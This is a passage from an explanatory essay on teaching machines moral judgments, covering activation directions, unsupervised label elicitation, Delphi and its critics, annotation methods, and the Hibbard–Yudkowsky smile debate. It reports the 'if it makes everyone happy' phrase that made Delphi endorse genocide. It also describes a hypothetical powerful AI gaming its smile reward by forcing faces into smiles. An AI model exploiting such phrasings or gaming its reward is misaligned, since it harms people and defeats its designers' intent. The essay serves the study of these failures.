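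Yu and colleagues checked this on Reddit posts that people had labelled and that hadn't been used to compute the directions. All five concerns were detectable in all seven base models, so instruction training can't be the source of these distinctions, although it strengthened some and weakened others.

The separation is weak, however. The gap between the two groups' scores was 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group, so the groups overlapped heavily. In the median base model, a labelled post outscored a comparison post about 61% of the time for authority, the most separable concern, and 56% of the time for loyalty, where chance is 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer of each model that best separated the posts in the expected direction. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers,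 on average across the five concerns. Instruction training reduced that share to 4%.

To test whether the directions affect what a model does, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of each one to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding the care direction should raise the model's ratings on the care items, and subtracting it should lower them. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings changed roughly in proportion to the multiple added. In the 11 models that were also given a general knowledge test, changing the activations this way lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points. The questionnaire results are better evidence than the Reddit scores that the models use the directions rather than just contain them.

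But both sets of scenes show people doing something wrong. The directions distinguish moral concerns from etiquette, so they can't show whether a model distinguishes an endorsed killing from a condemned one. Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found some that respond to descriptions of atrocities. One responded to a mention of the Holocaust, while another with the same label responded to the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*. A third, for extreme suffering and atrocity, responded to an account of maggots eating rabbits. These features seem to track a topic, so they have a similar limit. A better test would compare activations for the two versions of Orlec, which have the same topic but opposite verdicts from the narrator.

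### Coherence and its mirror image

Another way to get verdicts out of a base model is to have it label a set of moral statements so that the labels fit together. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did this with four models and no human labels. They used a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which searches for labels that make each other predictable:

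1. Give a few statements, typically eight, random labels of "true" or "false".
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions, for example if "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both "true".
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

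The search returns to statements it has already labelled, so it can correct earlier mistakes. The score is

score = α × (sum of log P(label | statement, all the other labels)) − number of contradictions,

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested the method on 2,024 statements from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' everyday moral judgments. The labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time in every model, including a small Llama model that did barely better than chance when asked directly. The method was also more accurate than the chat versions of the models. On ETHICS, a benchmark with sections for different kinds of moral reasoning, the small Llama model went from 65% to 86% on commonsense cases but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Some of this accuracy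 may come from memorization, since Norm Bank reuses datasets that were public before developers trained these models. Still, a base model clearly contains a good deal of information about what people condemn that simple questions don't bring out.

Can coherence alone tell a set of verdicts from its reverse? Suppose the statements are:

- (1) Killing the farmers was worse than sparing them.
- (2) Sparing the farmers was worse than killing them.
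- (3) Jeering at the woman was worse than helping her.
- (4) Helping the woman was worse than jeering at her.

If one statement in each pair must be true, there are four possible labellings. The probabilities below are made up, and the sums use natural logarithms.

| True statements | Chance of each label, from coherence alone | Sum of logs | Chance once "worse" has its usual meaning | Sum of logs |
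|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0.8 | −0.89 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0.5 | −2.77 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0.5 | −2.77 |

Coherence rules out mixed labellings, such as one that condemns the massacre but approves of jeering at the woman who tried to stop it. It leaves a tie between a humane labelling and its exact reverse, because the killers' judgments support each other just as well. Only the usual meanings of words like "worse" and "true" break the tie. Even a slight difference could be decisive, because the one in this example would add up to about 348 over 2,024 statements.

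Wen and colleagues give a similar example about lying and honesty, and they too rely on the model's understanding of "harmless" to favour one labelling over its reverse. That understanding comes from the training text. For a model trained only on the militia's newspapers, the reverse labelling might be more natural, and the search would then choose it.

Reversed labels are sometimes easier to detect for questions of fact. If three people give different answers to a sum, at most one can be right, so reversing the labels "true, false, false" creates a contradiction by making two of them right. Reversing the labels on pairs of opposite moral verdicts creates no contradiction, because exactly one verdict in each pair is still labeled true.

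The experiments fit this account. An older method that relies on logical consistency alone can't determine which of its two directions means "true", so Wen and colleagues scored it using whichever direction did better on the test. Choosing the direction this way takes only one bit of human judgment, but for moral verdicts that bit would determine whether massacres are labeled good or bad. Their own method is more robust. When they started the search with entirely wrong labels on a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately. They attribute this to the search's ability to correct early mistakes, but it could correct them toward the truth only if the model already tended toward true answers.

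The method also fails when the model lacks the concept. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the model judge which poems were better, without telling it about the preference. The model picked the preferred poems no more often than it would have by guessing.

Another reason for caution is that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had trouble reproducing the original results. When they ran the search on comparisons of chatbot answers, accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Much simpler methods, such as showing the model its own earlier answers as examples, came close to the reported results on some datasets, which suggests that those results come mostly from what the model already knows. They also warn that such methods may fail when some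 human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong, which is true of the beliefs in a lot of propaganda.

A model may also find a different concept from the one requested. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that a model could sort by either factual accuracy or political leaning. Most of the methods they tried, including a lower-compute variant of the coherence search, sorted by political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. A model asked which killings were unjust might similarly sort them by which side did the killing.

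Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with contested political claims, hoping the methods would give high confidence on the maths and low confidence on the politics. None of the methods did this reliably. The hanging in Pakdasht is also contested. If a search must label "the hanging was just" true or false, the label won't show that informed people disagree.

### Keeping "is" and "ought" apart

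A written record mixes what happened, what people predicted and what they thought should happen. Alizadeh and colleagues came across a sign that models separate these to some extent. They used a benchmark from an experiment with Delphi, an earlier program that predicts people's moral judgments. The benchmark combines 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, each written both as a claim that the group has the right and as a claim that it should have it. A model erred if it failed to affirm a right or accepted a violation such as slavery.

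Base models made errors in about 12% of cases, chat models in about 10%, and the coherence search in about 4%. All the models made fewer errors on the "should" form. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations to avoid bias.

That seems plausible, but some of the errors on the "have" form may not be errors. One of the rights is the right to leave one's own country, and one of the groups is people from North Korea. The scoring treats denying that North Koreans "have" this right as bias, but someone who denies it may be describing the government accurately while believing that everyone is entitled to the right.

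Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested the distinction directly. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generate 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each has two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The model answers two questions about them, who is *likely* to get the better outcome and who *should* get it. The main measure is

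separation = share of equal verdicts on "should" − share of equal verdicts on "likely".

A model will score close to 1 if it predicts discrimination but doesn't recommend it, and about 0 if it answers both questions the same way.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average separation, at 0.55 and 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. Some scenarios included an instruction to pick exactly one candidate, and without that instruction GPT-5.5 scored about 0.02. The other three models separated the questions in some domains but not in others. GPT-5.5's low score doesn't mean it recommended discrimination. When the candidates differed in race, it predicted different outcomes for them in only 2% of scenarios, compared with 82% for Opus. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that declining to predict may sometimes be reasonable caution, which their measure penalises.

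A model could confuse whether a crowd approved of an event with whether the event was right. It might cite the applause in Kaunas when someone asks whether the massacre was right. Or it might deny that anyone in the yard approved, because nobody should have. The second mistake would make the model useless for learning what people endorsed, even though it sounds kinder.

The scores are sensitive to wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing one word, such as "should" or "likely", shifted a model's average separation by as much as 0.46. When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever came first, so their choices revealed little about their values. The measure does not account for whether a prediction is correct. A high score shows at most that a model answers the two questions differently, and its answer to "should" could still be a prediction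 of what people would say.

### Whose verdict is the default?

The most serious objection to learning values from records is that the machine will learn the standpoint of whoever wrote most of them. The Moral Choice Machine's scores changed with the period its texts came from, and modern datasets have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) points out that Social Chemistry 101, a widely used collection of social rules, draws on Reddit forums where people judge each other's quarrels. It describes those users' norms as often confrontational and justice-seeking. A machine that learned from these forums how to judge the handling of family secrets might approve of exposing them too readily.

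Nguyen and colleagues also tested how easily a model takes on a different standpoint. They had a language model rewrite fairness rules from the collection into opposite, self-serving ones, then gave three models some further training on either the originals or the reversals. The models then faced dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret. Those trained on the reversed rules shifted from justifying their choices by safety to justifying them by self-interest, even though their earlier training had given them plenty of ordinary morality. Instructions in the prompt could also bring out or suppress the self-interested reasoning, whichever rules a model had learned.

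The objection is too simple as it stands, though, because a language model doesn't average its sources into one opinion. It can distinguish the mayor's letter from the court's judgment even if such letters outnumber the judgments. The majority probably most influences the model's default answer when a question doesn't specify a standpoint.

The "majority" also depends on what one counts. Suppose 300 documents about Orlec survive: 270 reprints of one newspaper article, 20 letters by five officials, and ten testimonies by ten survivors. The article and the letters all approve of the massacre, so approval appears in 97% of the documents but comes from only six of the 16 writers (38%). Many developers remove duplicates, which would eliminate the reprints, but choosing between counting documents and counting writers is a decision about whose view should count. Under either count, the survivors'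 share also depends on how many of them the militia left alive, which is an odd basis for weighing their view.

A machine could do better than counting by learning how people assess sources. Historians write about propaganda, forged confessions and witnesses who had reason to lie, and a model trained on their work could apply the same standards to the Orlec newspaper. It might take into account that the paper needed the militia's permission to print, and that the mayor had more to gain from the theft story than the survivors had from denying it. This would correct many false beliefs about what happened, but it would do less to correct values that nearly all the surviving writers shared, because few of them would have thought those values needed defending.

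Some standpoints are missing from the written record. Many victims of massacres couldn't write or didn't live to, and no weighting of documents can restore an account that nobody wrote. If developers ask people for their verdicts and record who answered, the choice of standpoint at least doesn't depend on what happened to be published.

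## Learning from people's stated verdicts

A developer who wants to know what people think of a hanging can describe it to them, ask for their opinion, and train a machine to predict the answers. This removes much of the guesswork of interpreting reactions, because respondents know which event they are judging, and someone answering at home has less reason to fake approval than a spectator surrounded by armed men. But the answers still depend on who responds, how the question is worded, and what respondents know about other people's opinions.

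### ETHICS, Norm Bank and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of labelled written scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The paper found that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict people's basic ethical judgments.

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from far more verdicts. *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) first described the system, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account. Its developers built the training set, Norm Bank, by converting existing datasets into 1.7 million questions and answers. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry 101, and some of the rest came from ETHICS.

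The conversion turned single verdicts into several examples. If a crowd worker wrote "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", the developers kept the statement with the answer "yes, it is kind" and added a reversed version, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". They also combined actions with different amounts of background and turned statements into questions. Norm Bank therefore contains fewer independent human verdicts than examples.

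Delphi was built from a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained to answer commonsense questions. Given a situation, it classified the action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and added a short phrase such as "it's rude". On 1,000 examples from outside its training data, human evaluators accepted 92.8% of its answers. GPT-3, a general language model, scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with 30. Delphi had the advantage of training on this dataset's conventions. It also reached 86.9% on an automatic test when trained on only a thousandth of the data, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned much of what the task required.

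Delphi was fairly good at taking context into account. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When an added detail changed people's judgments, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the change matched too.

Delphi did worse with unusual contexts. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which is separate from Delphi's Commonsense Norm Bank, noted that Delphi labelled yelling inappropriate, although people don't mind it on a roller coaster. Its annotators were given a behaviour and asked for situations in which people would expect it, allow it or be surprised by it, which reverses the order used for most datasets.

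The institute put Delphi on a public website in late 2021, and it received millions of inputs in its first few weeks (AI2, 2021). Users soon found ways to manipulate it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, adding "if it makes everyone happy" could get Delphi to approve of any immoral act. When someone asked whether to commit genocide on that condition, it answered "you should" (IFLScience, *Ethical AI Trained To Offer Moral Advice*).

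This is the same mistake the cheer detector made, but with words. Delphi had probably learned from everyday examples that making people happy counts in an action's favour, but not how little it counts when the action is a massacre. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Norm Bank had too few examples of such trade-offs.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how Delphi's website added a disclaimer within days and soon required users to accept terms and conditions. The developers then had annotators check Delphi's answers to 78,131 of the public's queries, and used the results to train a successor, Delphi+. They tested both versions on the human rights statements that Alizadeh and colleagues later used for other models. Delphi denied that a group had a right in 1.3% of cases, and Delphi+ in 0.7%. When the statements said that groups "should have" the rights, the figures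 were 0.2% and 0.1%.

Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, also judged paraphrases and parts of a situation, and applied rules such as "do not kill". It then searched for the verdict that conflicted least with those judgments and rules. It gave a negative verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". Like the coherence search on base models, this method looks for judgments that fit together, but the outside rules make it less likely to settle on a set of reversed judgments. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions from the website and fell by 2.0% on Norm Bank.

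### Is an average opinion a verdict?

Delphi's main critics, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), called systems like it "unsafe at any accuracy" in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argued that Delphi could at best reproduce the answers that the people behind its training data gave at the time. Those people were crowd workers, overwhelmingly white and American where the datasets reported demographics. But Delphi's answers took the form "it's wrong", with no mention of whose opinion this was.

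Talat and colleagues compare learning morality from many people's verdicts with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, because the ox had a true weight and the errors mostly cancelled out. They hold that morality has no such measurable answer. Even someone who believes in moral facts should doubt that averaging would find them, because errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and people often share prejudices. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility toward Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A program that learned from a representative sample there would learn that hostility.

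They also argue that societies revise their values through debate, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it accountable. A crowd worker could defend their own verdict, but Delphi combines many workers' verdicts into new ones that none of them gave. Some of its answers weren't moral judgments. For example, it called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", presumably as a health warning.

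The developers reply that Delphi is descriptive. They released Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, which they don't necessarily endorse, and they say Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on how to live. In a statement quoted in Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, they said Delphi reflected how an "average" American might judge, and probably the views of majority groups.

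Jiang and colleagues also defend learning from examples, because abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when a lie would spare someone's feelings, and because researchers who choose the rules have to rely more on their own values. They trace their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that presenting many people with many cases could reveal the patterns in their moral judgments. Rawls later held that ethics must "work from both ends", using general principles to correct common judgments and common judgments to correct the principles. The developers see Delphi as the first half of this process, and Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid as early attempts at the second.

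This defends the research well, but the website less well. Delphi answered "it's wrong", not "most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong", and a disclaimer elsewhere on the page doesn't turn a verdict into a report of opinion. Talat and colleagues are right about that, but their objection is much weaker against a system that reports whose judgments it is predicting.

The appeal to Rawls also weakens the claim that learning from examples keeps the developers' values out. Somebody has to decide which of the crowd's judgments are prejudices before correcting them. The developers did this when they chose queries about social justice for Delphi+, and when they counted every denial of a human right as an error. Those seem like good choices for measuring bias, but they are moral choices, and Jiang and colleagues accept that complete neutrality may be impossible.

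### Recording disagreement or training it away

A machine can report whose judgment it is predicting only if its data preserve people's disagreements. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide in advance whether to record different beliefs or have annotators apply a single one. The developers of many datasets instead let annotators use their own judgment and then keep only the majority's label, so the data neither represent the range of beliefs well nor apply one belief consistently.

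Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, another followed detailed guidelines, and a third had only a short definition of hate speech. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.

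| Instructions | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The 73.9% agreement is only about seven points above the roughly 67% that the formula implies for chance. The short definition didn't help, so the improvement seems to have come from the details in the guidelines.

High agreement shows that people can apply a standard consistently, but the standard may still be bad. The Orlec militia could have written detailed guidelines for identifying "thieves" and trained its members to apply them with a kappa of 0.78. But written guidelines let outsiders see the standard and object to it, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can debate with Delphi.

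Recording disagreement is better for learning which groups endorse an event. Suppose that 80 of 100 people in one country and 20 of 100 in another think Bijeh's hanging was just. Pooling the answers gives an even split, which describes neither country. A machine that kept the groups separate could report both figures. Keeping groups separate matters less for events that nearly everyone condemns, such as the massacre in Kaunas. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in eight countries which found that opinions about the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely, but that people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful.

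A good survey needs many more people than most datasets use, perhaps dozens or hundreds per item. Disagreement can also come from ignorance or carelessness, not only from different values. In the work by Ziems and colleagues, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal and another marked it as unexpected, probably because only the first knew of the tradition. A developer would need to ask what respondents believe about an event as well as how they judge it.

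### Asking for facts and asking for a judgment

Another way to reduce disagreement is to ask annotators only about facts and let a program apply the rule. If a forum bans threats, annotators could mark the comments that contain threats, and the program could classify them as violations. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly if a comment breaks the rule.

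They invented four codes, each with three forbidden features. An item breaks its code if it has any of them.

| Code | Forbidden features | Average gap between the two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
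| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive-looking | About 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscenity | About 10 points |

There were 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. For every item, 20 people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If someone answered yes to any feature, the program recorded a violation. The resulting labels are descriptive labels. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Their verdicts are normative labels. (Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that record annotators' own opinions.)

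People's answers implied more violations when they were asked about an item's features than when they were asked whether the item broke the code, although the methods should logically agree because the code depends only on the features. The gap in the table is the absolute difference between the percentages of people whose answers indicated a violation under each method, averaged over items.

Some of that gap is noise. If two groups of 20 answered the same question about an item that split people evenly, their percentages would differ by about 12.5 points on average. The signed difference is better evidence, because random differences tend to cancel out. On this measure, the violation rate implied by descriptive labels was higher by less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. All four were statistically significant.

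The share of items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The share for comments is no higher than chance would produce at the threshold Balagopalan and colleagues used, but the share for meals is far higher. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, the share was 63%. The researchers had picked items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so the gap between labels might be smaller for a random selection.

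People who judged items against the code were also less likely to mark the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features, so the program's three chances to find a violation don't fully explain the result. Asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the labels differed only because the people who read the code knew more about the purpose of the task. An outfit, for example, may seem revealing for an office but not for a party. The researchers asked another group about the features and told them the setting, such as that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's labels still differed significantly from the normative ones for every code. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant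 difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, it increased the share of items whose labels differed from the normative ones from about 4% to 10%.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained programs on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted normative labels for new items. Programs trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations, though some of the differences for comments were not statistically significant. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the smaller model and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%.

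Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is only slightly inaccurate, but if someone rules that the dog breaks the code, its owner might lose their home. Another possible explanation is shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative concept covers have nothing in common that can be described without evaluative words.

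Whatever the explanation, a developer can't assume that applying a rule to factual labels will reproduce people's judgments. Suppose annotators say whether a prisoner suffered, whether the trial was hasty and whether children watched, and a program calls the execution unjust if any answer is yes. The program might condemn executions that similar annotators would accept if asked directly. Those annotators wouldn't necessarily be right, because leniency in close cases protects the accused but can leave others unprotected, such as the target of a comment that was in fact a threat. The participants were crowd workers in the United States and Canada judging clothes, food, dogs and comments, so the gap between the two methods could be larger, smaller or reversed for executions.

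### Verdicts that follow other people's

Even when a question is well worded, a person's answer may depend on how others answered. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, studied what happens when people learn how others judged the same case. They took 135 disputes and 54,827 user verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 2,159 participants read two disputes, gave a verdict and a confidence rating for each, and later answered again. Participants saw no arguments in between, but some saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain the users on each side seemed, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

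Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. They counted it as strengthened if the person kept the verdict and became more confident, leaving out people who had started at full confidence.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many agreed | 15.9% | 25.9% |
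| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants were much more likely to weaken their judgments when they learned they were in the minority. Among those who saw only how many Reddit users agreed with them, 27.3% of judgments weakened when most users disagreed, compared with 7.9% when most agreed. Among those who saw only how certain each side was, 18.5% of judgments weakened when the participant's own side seemed less certain, compared with 5.3% otherwise.

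When participants saw both sides, confidence on their own side was still associated with less weakening of their views, but confidence on the other side no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority with good reasons hold out against a majority, or protect a mistaken group from correction.

These changes were small and followed brief summaries of strangers' opinions, and the study didn't test whether the changes lasted. The disputes were mostly about family, money and work, though the effects didn't vary consistently with how serious a dispute was. We can't infer from this how much a cheering crowd would affect someone's view of a hanging. But people in a crowd get a much more vivid sense of others' apparent opinions than these participants did, and they may face far worse consequences for disagreeing.

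If annotators see earlier answers, they may copy them instead of judging independently. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting each annotator's verdict before showing them anyone else's. This is harder on a public forum, where people can read existing comments before adding their own. A widely used assistant that told people what most others think could also influence the opinions they give in the next survey, and a model trained on that survey would then learn partly from opinions the assistant had shaped.

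### What it means to outrank the annotators

If people disagree, make mistakes and influence one another, a machine might do better than most of them at labelling moral content. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) report that language models typically rank among the top quarter of human annotators. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, which nearly 700 people had labelled.

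To rank annotators who disagree, one needs an estimate of the right answer. Skorski and Landowska estimated the answers and each annotator's reliability together, using

P(answer is k | all labels) ∝ (how common k is) × (chance of each annotator's label if k is right, multiplied together).

Suppose that 30% of texts express concern about harm. Anna flags 90% of these texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Ben flags 50% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If Anna flags a text and Ben doesn't, the weight is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135 for the text expressing concern and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0665 for it not doing so. The text therefore has about a 67% chance of expressing concern about harm. Ben's failure to flag it is only weak evidence against this because he misses half of such texts.

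The models did better mainly because they missed fewer moral concerns. On average, they missed 19.4% of the concerns that this method treated as present, while people missed 52.7%. The models raised more false alarms, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people. Averaging the success rates on texts with and without a concern gives about 82% for the models and 69% for people.

The rankings are less impressive for the Reddit comments. Only six trained coders labelled them, so a model could reach the top quarter by beating five or six people. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content. The method also estimates the correct answers from the annotators' own labels, counting the model as one more annotator. If most annotators shared a blind spot, the estimates could reflect it.

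More importantly, the annotators marked whether a text expressed concerns such as care or loyalty, without judging what was right or wrong. If a pamphlet praised the Kaunas killers for their loyalty to the nation, the correct label would be "loyalty", and a model that condemned the massacre but missed the appeal to loyalty would lose marks.

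## Whether the learned concept carries over to new cases

However many verdicts a machine learns from, people will eventually do something that no annotator has judged. Someone who understands the word "atrocity" can apply it to a massacre in a country they know nothing about, committed with a weapon invented after they learned the word. A machine trained on labelled examples might not be able to do the same. Two researchers argued about this twenty years ago, using smiles as their example. Philosophers have argued for longer about whether words like "cruel" follow any pattern that an outsider could pick up.

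### Smiles and pictures of smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that love people. He didn't trust fixed laws for robots, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He suggested that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then build what these machines learn into more intelligent ones as a reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

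Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter that Hibbard (2006) quotes in *Reply to AIRisk*. Yudkowsky asked whether the machine would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

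Hibbard thought this was absurd, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a drawing from a face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do.

In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with classifying them. Any program can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. But whether both count as smiles can't be determined from the photographs alone, because it depends on the concept the program has learned. Suppose the training examples are three smiles marked positive and some frowns, cats and boats marked negative. Both "smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit all these labels. Only the second concept includes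 tiny smiley faces, and the examples contain none.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In his reply to Hibbard's emails (Yudkowsky, 2006), he wrote that somebody who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

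Many concepts fit the same set of examples, even in a toy case. Suppose a machine records only three facts about an event: whether somebody died, whether a court had ordered it, and whether a crowd cheered. There are eight combinations of these facts and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into good and bad. Labels for the stadium, Pakdasht and Kaunas would rule out all but 2⁵ = 32. Each of the five unlabelled combinations is good under 16 of the remaining concepts and bad under the other 16. The labels therefore provide no guidance about a new combination unless the machine favours some concepts from the start. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. For black-and-white images 256 pixels wide and high, Yudkowsky put the number of possible concepts at 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

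This shows that learning needs an inductive bias. Children learning the word "dog" need one too. The question is whether a machine's bias is close enough to ours. Hibbard's confidence in better recognition doesn't settle this, because recognition counts as "better" only if it sorts the cases as humans do.

Some new cases also raise considerations that had no influence on the old labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who was at the center of a long dispute over her feeding tube. He argued that pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures had no reason to consider such cases. His argument seems right for pictures, but it is less convincing for a machine that reads, because people wrote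 about duties to the dying and what makes someone a person long before feeding tubes existed.

### From recognising smiles to producing them

Hibbard's original design would have been dangerous even with a perfect smile detector. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Yudkowsky predicted that with enough power it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start making copies of them. The detector would correctly identify these as smiles, but the design would still fail because it rewarded smiles, which are only evidence of happiness.

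Hibbard had already changed his design in 2004, when he proposed a machine with two learning processes. The first would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the second would seek the happiness that the first recognised. By 2006 he had rejected hard-wired recognition, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of the design. In this version, the machine would give unhappiness extra weight and count anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

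Yudkowsky dismissed these changes as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He argued that a machine rewarded for agreement could mass-produce things that it classified as people saying yes. Hibbard's rule about the dead blocks the particular disaster he had in mind, but a powerful machine would search through far more plans than its designers could, including ones they had written no rule against.

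An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this problem. Suppose a classifier scores a million possible plans and is badly wrong about ten of them, all atrocities, which it scores at 0.99. The best of the good plans score 0.95. Testing it on randomly chosen plans will turn up, on average, one error in every 100,000. But a machine that searches for the plan with the highest score and carries it out will choose an atrocity every time. Delphi's users did a small search of this kind by hand when they found that adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make it label genocide acceptable.

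### Have language models refuted Yudkowsky?

A current chatbot can tell a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces from one full of happy people. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this sort of success should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and anyone could ask it to. Barnett took this as evidence that specifying human values in a form a machine can use is easier than MIRI had suggested.

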